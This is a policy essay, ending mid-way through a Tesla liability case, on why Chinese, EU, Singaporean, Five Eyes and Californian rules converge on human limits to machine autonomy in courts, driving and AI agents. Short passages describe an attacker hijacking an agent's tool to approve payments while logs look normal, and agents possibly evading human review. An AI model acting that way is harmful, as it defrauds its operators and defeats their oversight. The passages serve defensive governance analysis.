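# Why different political systems set similar limits on machine autonomy without coordinating

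## What does it mean for limits on machine autonomy to arise without coordination?

Many governments limit what machines may do on their own, and governments with little else in common often choose similar limits, as they have for courts. In September 2025 Liu Guixiang, a judge of China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, described AI as an assistant that does not decide cases and insisted that final decisions rest with humans, as Yoo (2025) reported in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) dates the court's position to its December 2022 Opinions (guidance for lower courts) on artificial intelligence in judicial work. *Recital 61* (2024) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, similarly states that AI tools may support a judge but not replace one, and that "the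 final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity."

One of these texts comes from a one-party state and the other from a union of 27 democracies. Perhaps one side copied the other, both followed a third model, or each set its limits independently because officials in Beijing and Brussels saw the same problem. The explanation matters because limits are more likely to survive a diplomatic quarrel if each government needs them for its own reasons than if they rest on an agreement or on fashion.

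### Four kinds of limit

Autonomy here means what a machine may do without a person's agreement. It is not the same as ability. A simple thermostat has some autonomy, while a chess program that beats every human player has almost none if it only suggests moves.

Approval before action means that an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as sending messages or changing files) may prepare a payment, but no money moves until a person agrees. Under restricted operating conditions, the machine can act without anyone's agreement but is not allowed to run outside those conditions. Some decisions stay reserved for people however good the machine becomes, as with the court judgment above. Finally, a rule can name an answerable party, a person or company that must answer for what the machine does. This doesn't stop the machine directly, but it counts as a limit because it gives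 that party a reason to stop it.

Real rules mix these. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) summarises Shanghai's measures for testing automated vehicles, which took effect on 30 October 2026. Its compiler used language models and warns that the guide is not authoritative. Under the measures, each remote safety officer watches one vehicle by default, or up to three with approval. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The company must also suspend operations at once after specified serious crashes.

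### The driving levels

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for such limits. The engineers' association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The level depends on the roles the design gives the human and the system. It applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so one car can offer features at several levels.

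Three of the levels matter most for limits on autonomy, and *Driving Automation Definitions* gives them in plain language:

- At Level 2 the feature handles both steering and speed, but the person is still driving and must watch the road constantly.
- At Level 3 the person is not driving, but must take over when the system asks, because safety may depend on it.
- At Level 4 safety no longer depends on a person taking over. Either someone may still have to drive to reach the destination, or the vehicle cannot reach every destination. Robotaxis are of the latter sort.

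A driving feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as freeway traffic jams or one neighbourhood in good weather. Between Level 2 and Level 4, the limit changes from constant human attention to a boundary on places and weather. Level 3 is awkward because it needs both the boundary and a person ready to take over. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle of the scale as the part that confuses people most. It cites a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

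### Five causes of similar policy

Political scientists call it convergence when policies grow more alike over time. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) sorts the explanations in the literature into five causes.

In imposition, the bluntest mechanism, an outside power forces a government to adopt a policy, usually in exchange for something, as when an international lender makes loans conditional on open markets. Under international harmonisation, governments must obey law they have agreed to. In regulatory competition, governments adjust their rules to keep businesses that can move or threaten to. Transnational communication needs only information. A government may study what worked abroad, develop a solution with foreign experts, copy other governments for fear of being left behind, or adopt a model that an international body recommends.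 Holzinger and Knill illustrate the last mechanism, independent problem-solving, with people in a rainstorm who open their umbrellas at the same moment without consulting one another.

Harmonisation is coordination in the full sense. Communication covers most copying and some looser coordination, such as a standard that experts from several countries write together.

Each cause should leave different evidence. Holzinger and Knill predicted the direction of change, meaning whether rules become stricter or laxer on average, and later tested part of this scheme on environmental policy with Thomas Sommerer. The entries below on timing and wording are inferences from how each cause works.

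| Cause | Timing | Wording | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposition | Soon after the outside demand | Close to the model demanded | No prediction |
| International harmonisation | Members change their rules around an agreed date | As close as the agreement is specific | Stricter under minimum standards; little change in the average under one uniform standard |
| Regulatory competition | After a rival's move, among countries that trade heavily | Strictness converges; words need not | Laxer for rules on how firms produce; either way for rules on products |
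| Transnational communication | After a model appears abroad, and faster as adopters multiply | Shared phrases, sometimes shared mistakes | Stricter where an international body promotes a model; otherwise no prediction |
| Independent problem-solving | When the problem reaches each country | Similar aims in different words | No prediction |

Timing is the weakest of these clues for AI. When a technology arrives everywhere in the same year, governments will act at about the same time whether or not they coordinate.

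Holzinger and Knill acknowledge that people respond to the rainstorm in different ways, with some putting on a hat and others running for shelter. Countries that respond independently to the same problem should therefore resemble each other only in general terms, unless they were alike to begin with. In a later book chapter, *Theoretical framework*, Holzinger and Knill developed this into a hypothesis that countries would be most similar in whether they have a policy at all, less similar in the instruments they use, and least similar in the exact settings of those instruments.

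A rough test is how specific the shared rule is. It would be no surprise if two governments separately decided that a person should watch over driverless cars, but it would be more surprising if they separately chose the same number. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the city of Jiangmen in Guangdong province requires at least one safety officer per three vehicles in its own rules, the same ratio that Shanghai uses. The two cities could have chosen it separately, but they belong to one state and could easily have shared it.

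Holzinger and Knill define governments' choices as independent when the governments don't know of each other's choices. Few officials who write AI rules could meet that standard, since they read foreign drafts as part of the job. Elsewhere in the same article, Holzinger and Knill allow communication to play some part as long as it is not the main cause. Only this looser definition is usable here. Under it, a government's limit is independent if the government would have adopted roughly the same limit had the foreign rule never existed.

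Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, use the term "spurious diffusion" for similar policies that spread without influence between governments. For that to happen often, they argue, some problems must have a built-in rational solution, because otherwise many governments would be unlikely to reach the same answer separately. They call this assumption "questionable but defensible". It seems safer for the general rule that a person must be able to stop a machine than for any particular way of implementing that rule.

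### Galton's problem

Counting the countries that share a rule is a poor way to find out whether they arrived at it independently. This difficulty is called Galton's problem, after an objection Francis Galton raised in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs to a meeting of anthropologists. Galton objected that the customs of different societies might all derive from one model. *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* (Gilardi, 2012) explains that the comparison would then contain only one independent observation, however many societies it included.

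The driving levels are an example of this. China's 2020 draft national standard also had levels 0 to 5, and SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reported that the drafters used J3016 as their reference. They added requirements on monitoring whether the driver can take over. SAE also issues J3016 jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) says the joint version "tells the world that we're harmonized on the fundamentals." The American, Chinese and ISO documents with the same six levels therefore count as one observation. More coordination is coming. In November 2026 China joined the EU, the United States, Japan and others in asking a United Nations vehicle forum to authorise amendments to its automated-driving rules.

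Countries that use the same terms can still set their limits independently. For example, two countries can take the definition of Level 3 driving automation from the same document and decide separately whether to allow it on motorways.

Researchers often neglect Galton's point. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited studies that compare countries. Only 42% of the articles on economic development and 8% of those on cultural values included any attempt to correct for links between nations. The team then reran twelve published correlations with controls for geographic and linguistic closeness, and half of the results became compatible with no association.

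Corrections of that kind need data from many countries. With only a handful of jurisdictions, the evidence has to come from documents and the people who wrote them. Gilardi retells a clear example that the political scientist J. C. Sharman found in Venezuela's blacklist of tax havens. The Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature, and because Mexico's list had included Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself by copying it. The evidence is usually weaker. For example, before Bolivia privatised its pensions, an official from its finance ministry had attended a speech by the architect of Chile's privatisation.

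Finding no trace of copying proves much less than finding one, since a careful drafter would remove a stray reference to the Mexican legislature. The order of events doesn't prove much either. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* compares governments that learn from one another with governments that learn only from their own experience. The two produce such similar patterns that much accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from independent action. So the fact that China's Opinions preceded the EU's AI Act by more than a year is not evidence that the EU borrowed from China.

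The reasons given for the court rules are a better clue to whether they were copied. In the English text at China Justice Observer, the Opinions direct courts to build up their AI systems by 2025 to relieve judges of administrative work and improve anti-corruption efforts and court management. The European recital concerns judges' decision-making power and judicial independence. Different reasons for a similar limit fit independent problem-solving better than copying, although a government can borrow a rule and supply its own reasons.

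### Pressures that need no agreement

If governments reach similar limits separately, something at home must push them there. Five candidates stand out.

- Liability, the legal responsibility for harm, gives whoever would have to pay a reason to keep a person in charge of risky actions.
- Insurers that cannot estimate a machine's losses may refuse cover or attach conditions to it, and many companies will not operate uninsured.
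- Through purchasing, a government agency can decline to buy systems that act alone, and so set a limit without passing a law.
- Operators, the companies or agencies that put a system to use, may hold it back because one bad failure would cost them more than the labour it saves.
- Public anger after a visible accident can lead officials to suspend a permit within days.

None of these requires an election. Braun and Gilardi's model of policy change helps to show why. A government with policy *i* compares it with an alternative *j*. The payoff *U* of each policy combines votes with the government's own preferences. The effectiveness of the old policy is *m* and that of the new one is *n*, each between 0 and 1. Change costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*. The government then switches when

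*nU<sub>j</sub>* − *mU<sub>i</sub>* > *C*/*p*.

New machines mainly affect *m*. A traffic law that assumes a human driver works badly once there is no driver, in both Shanghai and San Francisco. Votes enter only through *U*. For a one-party state, *U* must be read more broadly to include the ruling party's fear of discontent, and Braun and Gilardi did not build the model with such states in mind.

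Several of the pressures are already visible in China. The Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, describes it as an outline of how courts should assess liability for AI harms. Lv (2026), in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, lists autonomous vehicle crashes among the matters "of great public concern" that the guidance focuses on. Jiangmen requires insurance for paid driverless pilots. It is less certain how strong these pressures are, because a party that controls the courts and the largest insurers can ease several of them at once, which few elected governments could do.

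### Similar words, different practice

Holzinger and Knill restricted their theory to the policies governments adopt, because adoption is "a poor predictor" of implementation. The court rules show how wide the gap between the two can be. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, police, prosecutors, courts and defence lawyers use AI in criminal justice throughout China, with no dedicated legislation and no mandatory or systematic training. A judge there could read an AI summary, skip the file and sign. Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm quoted by Caixin Global, warns against this and wants judges to review the details of cases themselves. The European wording has a similar weakness, since a judge who accepts every suggestion from a machine has still formally made the decision.

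SAE International's J3016 standard for driving automation defines a person's role by what the system's design expects of them, not by what they actually do. Under this definition, a driver who stops watching the road while the car keeps its own distance from traffic is still the driver.

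## How alike are the rules for AI agents across countries, and how much was copied?

Three sets of officials published limits for AI agents within sixteen weeks in 2026. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 22 January. On 1 May six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A week later three Chinese authorities issued their Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a full English translation.

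All three sets of officials want human control over some of an agent's actions, limits on its access, and a record of what it did, though they agree less on the details.

| | Singapore | Five Eyes agencies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | No absolute list; final decisions in fields such as health care and law need approval | Agents do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | One category of decisions belongs to users alone; regulators choose permitted uses in sensitive sectors |
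| Approval | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually | Before high-impact actions, such as system resets | Before any decision in the category that needs the user's authorisation |
| Permissions | Minimum tools and data; never more authority than the user has | Minimum access; agents cannot change their own privileges | Agents stay within the user's authorisation |
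| Records | Logs of each step and each delegation of authority | Comprehensive logs that agents cannot alter | Traceable records in key uses, possibly on a blockchain |
| Answerability | The organisation that deploys the agent, and the people who oversee it | The organisation assigns responsibility for errors in advance | Platform rules and user agreements divide responsibility; product recalls in sensitive sectors |

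### Who decides

Clause 6 of the Implementation Opinions distinguishes between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and have the final say over it. In a hypothetical case, a household shopping agent might reorder soap without asking, ask before buying a washing machine, and leave any decision to borrow money to the householder. The clause calls for clear boundaries between the three categories but doesn't assign specific decisions to them. As Geopolitechs points out, developers still have to work out whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans.

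The clause is also puzzling. If users have the final say even over what an agent does alone, autonomous decisions differ from authorised ones mainly in timing, since the user overrules the agent afterwards instead of agreeing beforehand. Overruling it afterwards works well enough for a calendar entry but is little use once the agent has paid a fraudster.

Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies avoid this problem by basing the need for approval on an action's consequences. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, outgoing messages and the permanent deletion of data. The Five Eyes agencies want approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, and they want people to review any request to delete logs before it goes through. Clause 6 has no such test, so a Chinese user could apparently authorise all future payments at once, although a regulator could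 still forbid this in a sensitive sector.

The texts also give authority to different people. China's clause 6 gives it to the user. In Singapore, the organisation that deploys the agent sets the checkpoints and may let users add their own, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. The Five Eyes agencies let system designers or operators decide when an agent needs approval, and rule out leaving that decision to the agent. For a bank's customer-service agent, clause 6 seems meant to protect the customer, while the Five Eyes guidance mostly protects the bank.

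The widest gap is over where agents should be used. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and suggest that dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. Chinese officials are promoting agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 typical uses in the Implementation Opinions, and the University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) lists energy, health care and the judiciary among the sectors. Under clause 11, regulators decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and can require filing, testing and recalls. China would therefore allow agents in some fields where the Five Eyes agencies would exclude them for now, but under closer supervision.

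Human approval also fails if the person approves everything. IMDA gives this problem the most attention. It warns about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right, and advises organisations to keep approval requests short, train the people who answer them and audit the results. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, adds that organisations should monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. The Five Eyes agencies worry more about the agent and recommend regularly testing whether it can get around human review. Clause 10 of the Chinese text calls for joint review by people and machines, and for the ability to block an agent, but gives no way to check whether the reviewers are paying attention.

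### Access, records and answerability

The rules match most closely on permissions. Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies both invoke least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. Computer scientists had formulated this principle by the 1970s, so the fact that two texts from 2026 both include it is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other.

The Five Eyes agencies explain the danger with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies' remedies include giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire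 when the job ends.

IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It admits that current identity management systems struggle when one agent acts for several people or creates other agents. In clause 4, Chinese planners propose registration platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities, as part of what the authorities call an intelligent internet. All three face the same problem, but Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies would have each organisation solve it, while Chinese planners want shared national infrastructure.

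Record-keeping follows a similar pattern. The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA both want detailed logs but concede that agents produce more of them than people can easily read. The Chinese authorities propose exploring blockchain and related technologies to make records that outsiders can verify, but only for key uses.

Singapore is the most direct about accountability. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, stay accountable for what the agents do, even when many companies helped build them. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability in their own policies. In clause 13, China asks platforms and service providers to set out rights and responsibilities in their rules and user agreements. None of these provisions settles who pays when an agent harms a third party.

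### Did the Chinese text become enforceable in July?

Singapore's framework and the Five Eyes guidance are advisory. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures. The Five Eyes agencies say their guide is general and not legal advice.

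The documents don't support the claim in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) that the Implementation Opinions were one of "two binding regulations" that China activated on 15 July. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced the text on 8 May as "implementation guidelines" and gave no later date for enforcement. The clauses that limit agents contain no effective date and no fines. The filing, testing and recalls in clause 11 must follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator needs some other rule to impose them. China's Administrative Penalty Law also bars policy documents of this rank from creating penalties.

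Two other Chinese texts do have July dates. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) gives 15 July as the effective date of separate measures on AI companions, which make providers liable for violations. *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) dates security guidelines for deploying agents to 1 July. Nair's other "binding regulation" was the companion measures, so the most likely explanation is that their start date was applied to the Implementation Opinions as well.

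Even so, few Chinese technology companies could comfortably ignore the Implementation Opinions, because they come from the country's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its industry ministry. Binding rules may also follow. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 legislative plan. But in July 2026, two months after they were published, the Opinions were still a policy that other rules would have to carry out.

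### The European Union's binding rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a legal requirement. It dates from 2024, before any of the three agent texts, and doesn't mention agents. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, whether or not they act alone.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to the task must be able to

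- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

For most high-risk systems, then, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but does not require them to approve each action. An agent could rank a thousand job applicants without anyone approving any step, as long as a trained person could understand, overrule and stop it. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely by face or another bodily feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control.

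*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents and identified a "human oversight paradox", in which the law requires human control over systems whose purpose is to work without it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves the provider and the operator to decide how to balance human control and autonomy. No company has yet had to defend its decision under the Article, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

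The EU has a broad, binding rule that is not specific to agents, while Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies offer detailed but non-binding advice about agents. China's text is specific to agents but does not define its most important boundaries.

### Looking for signs of copying

Six agencies wrote the Five Eyes guidance together, so it counts as one case even though it covers five countries. The three texts on AI agents together cover seven countries but give at most three independent observations.

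Even three may be too many. IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies don't cite each other, but both cite work on agent security by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks. Some of their agreement must come from this shared source. Similarly, Article 14 and Singapore's framework both mention automation bias, and some of that overlap must come from earlier research, since psychologists were studying the bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s.

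It is harder to tell whether China copied. On dates alone, copying from the Five Eyes agencies is very unlikely, because three Chinese authorities would have had only a week to draft, agree and publish. Singapore's framework had been public for fifteen weeks, long enough to borrow from, but Chinese work on agents had begun before it. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), an industry standard, took effect on 10 October 2025, more than three months before Singapore's launch. A week after the standard took effect, DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, described specific regulation of agents in China as nascent.

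The wording gives little sign of borrowing either. China defines agents by their capacity for autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. IMDA defines them by their ability to plan and act over several steps toward a user's goal. The closest match in Singapore's framework to China's three kinds of decision is a four-level scale of human involvement, from directing every step to only observing. But the scale describes how a person and an agent share a task, while clause 6 sorts individual decisions, and an official copying the scale would probably have kept more of it.

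Chinese officials also explain their text by domestic policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents the Opinions as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set a target of more than 70% adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027. The Q&A also lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as risks. A regulator could worry about all of these without having read anything from Singapore. The lack of any mention of Singapore is only weak evidence against copying.

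Ideas had ways to spread between countries. Singapore launched its framework publicly, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Version 1.5 includes case studies from the Chinese company Tencent and from Ant International, a payments company that grew out of China's Ant Group. These show that Chinese companies were in touch with Singapore's regulator, IMDA, but it published that version twelve days after the Chinese text, so they don't show that anything passed to Beijing beforehand. Engineers can also share ideas through standards work. Geopolitechs reports that Huawei and Lenovo have joined an association that works on common standards for agents under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects.

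The guidance on agents that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published in August 2026 is a documented case of borrowing from the mainland. As summarised in Reed Smith's *Hong Kong's new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy in agentic* (2026), it describes agentic AI by the same five abilities as the mainland text, in the same order. In a footnote to the security checklist, the commissioner's office credits the mainland's July security guidelines (PCPD, 2026). No comparable evidence from sequence, wording or citation links Beijing's text to Singapore's or to the Five Eyes guidance.

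A common trigger explains the timing better. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes how open-source agents spread quickly in China and elsewhere from late 2025, while security researchers showed that attackers could steal credentials through them or trick them into unauthorised actions. Regulators in several countries faced the same new software within a few months. China would probably have adopted similar rules even if Singapore had published nothing, which is enough to meet the looser definition of independence. The case for independence is weaker with Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies, which drew on the same security literature.

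### Rules that countries negotiated or borrowed

United Nations vehicle regulations show how much closer rules become when governments negotiate them. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, a form of Level 3 driving. The original version allowed these systems to operate only up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the car had to wait at least ten seconds before it began to stop, except in an emergency. In 2022 the negotiators raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

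Countries that apply the regulation under a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so they need the same numbers. China and the United States are outside that agreement but belong to a looser one from 1998, under which members develop common technical regulations and then decide at home whether to adopt them. The agent texts have no shared figures like these. For example, none of them sets an amount above which a payment needs approval.

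Data protection law is a likely case of borrowing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual example is a bank that lets software alone refuse a loan. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2023 that Article 22 bans such decisions, with exceptions. An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and contest the result.

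China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, more than three years after the GDPR began to apply. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. Two legislatures seem unlikely to have separately combined "solely" with a threshold for serious effects. Like the GDPR, the Chinese law also lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data, and it applies to some organisations abroad.

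Even so, Chinese legislators changed the rule they probably borrowed. China's Article 24 forbids companies to use automated decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices, a practice that had angered Chinese shoppers for years. Companies that use such decisions for marketing must also offer an option without personal targeting or an easy way to refuse. Article 24 gives individuals a right to refuse where the EU's Article 22 sets a ban, so the person affected has to act first. Customers are unlikely to use that right if they never learn that software rejected their application.

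European AI rules may spread less readily than the GDPR did. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report Christoph's argument for this in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Once companies had rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the GDPR, keeping a weaker system for other markets would have saved them nothing. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. But Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code will find it cheaper to follow it worldwide. Human oversight looks closer to Christoph's case, because a company can pay a trained person to watch its system in Frankfurt without doing the same in other cities.

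### Similar forms, unequal force

Schwab and colleagues also provide the broadest evidence on whether similar rules carry similar weight. They examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no company at the frontier of AI development, which excluded the United States and China. They studied general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, rather than agents specifically. They coded individual provisions instead of counting laws, and covered four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no provision.

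The paper found that "jurisdictions converge on form, but diverge on force." Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five of those had more than one provision in each. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

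This fits Holzinger and Knill's prediction that countries would be most alike in whether they have a policy and less alike in its instruments. But the similarity can't show that the countries reached the shared form separately, because several of the governments took part in the same AI summits and in the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, where they had many chances to learn the same vocabulary. Counting provisions also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a major one.

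Differences in how binding the rules are can be explained more easily by domestic conditions. Four in five of the public bodies in the study had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and governments mostly sent incident reports through channels built for other purposes. Binding duties usually fell on organisations that deploy or buy AI, online platforms and firms already under supervision, because regulators had authority over them before the models arrived.

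## How does liability law keep a human answerable for the machine?

Courts can use existing law to make someone pay for harm caused by a machine that acts alone. The same rules made drivers, shipowners and manufacturers responsible for harm long before any vehicle could steer itself. Liability could therefore produce similar limits in countries whose governments never consulted one another.

### What it costs to remove a person

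A person or company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from a case about a missing human. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The bargee, whose job was to stay aboard and look after it, had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L*. An owner who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

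*B* < *PL*.

Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. By the same reasoning, a company that lets an AI agent pay invoices alone is negligent if hiring a person to approve large payments would cost less than the losses that person would probably prevent. As the agent improves, the probability of a loss, *P*, falls, and at some point the test no longer requires the person.

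Under product liability, manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. The injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective, not that the manufacturer was careless, although courts often judge a design against a safer alternative, which makes the two tests similar. A manufacturer can reduce its exposure by telling a person to supervise the machine, but a design that makes it easy for that person to stop watching may itself be defective.

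Criminal responsibility depends on a person's own conduct, and nobody can insure against a prison sentence. When a driver is in the car, prosecutors have an obvious defendant. Without a driver, they would have to prove an engineer or a company guilty, which is much harder. This gives governments, more than companies, a reason to keep a human in place.

A supervising human can save a company money in two ways, by preventing accidents and by taking part of the blame. Suppose that an accident causes a loss *L*. Its yearly probability is *p<sub>h</sub>* with a human supervisor and *p<sub>m</sub>* with the machine alone, and the company pays a share of the loss, *s<sub>h</sub>* or *s<sub>m</sub>*. Removing the human pays only if the wages saved, *W*, exceed the added legal cost:

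*W* > *L*(*p<sub>m</sub>s<sub>m</sub>* − *p<sub>h</sub>s<sub>h</sub>*).

If one accident a year for every 1,000 cars causes a $10 million loss, with or without supervision, and the company pays a third of the loss when a driver is supervising and all of it otherwise, then removing the driver costs the company about $6,700 per car each year. A carmaker whose customers supervise their own cars for free therefore has good reason to leave them in charge, even though they prevent no accidents in this example. A taxi company would save far more than $6,700 a year in wages by dismissing a driver.

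### Drunk drivers in Hangzhou and San Francisco

On 13 February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued a "guiding case" about a drunk man who had left his car to drive itself. The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* explains that lower courts are to refer to such cases when they decide similar ones. 郭 (2026) gives the fullest account in *已经醉酒的他将车辆“托付”智驾！发生事故致人受伤，被判处拘役三个月*, from the Yangtse Evening Post. The man, surnamed Wang, drove out of his housing compound in Hangzhou at about 1:15 a.m. and switched on the driver assistance. He had installed an illegal device that fooled the car's driver monitoring, which let him move to the passenger seat and fall asleep. At 1:37 the car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. Nobody was hurt. In September 2025 a district court sentenced him to a month and 15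 days in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, about $580.

China's top court held that an assistance system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject." Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that a driver who uses one bears full legal responsibility, even when sitting in another seat.

A week later Gail Pellerin, a member of California's state assembly, introduced AB 2502, a bill on the same problem. It specified that for drunk-driving offences, "drive" includes intentionally setting a car in motion at any level of automation from 0 to 3. Both houses passed it with no votes against, and no organisation registered opposition. According to CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2026.

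Newsom supported the bill's aim but objected to its wording. During the summer, senators had replaced the numbered levels with the phrase "driver support features" without defining it. SAE International uses that phrase only for Levels 0 to 2, but the bill also applied it to features that ask a person to take over, as at Level 3. Newsom warned that police and courts would have to settle questions about a car's software before they could decide whether a drunk person had been driving. He added that existing law had been enough to convict the driver whose arrest prompted the bill.

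California shows no sign of having taken the idea from China. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2502* (2026), an analysis of the bill, never mentions China and discusses only Californian law on what counts as driving. In it, Pellerin cites a Tesla driver who passed out on San Francisco's Bay Bridge in 2018 with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood, and who told the officer that the car was "on autopilot". The two countries share SAE's driving levels, but each government could see independently that drunk people were trusting their cars too much.

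The veto of AB 2502 strengthens the case that California and China reached the same result independently. California convicts drunk drivers at Level 2 without the bill because its courts ask whether a person intentionally made the vehicle move, however slightly. Both legal systems therefore relied on their existing drunk-driving rules. They might still differ over Level 3, which the bill would have covered and the Chinese case did not. Two Californian motoring clubs argued for including Level 3 because a driver may have only seconds to respond to a request to take over, which a drunk person cannot safely do.

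### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A manufacturer can be liable even when the driver is also responsible. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

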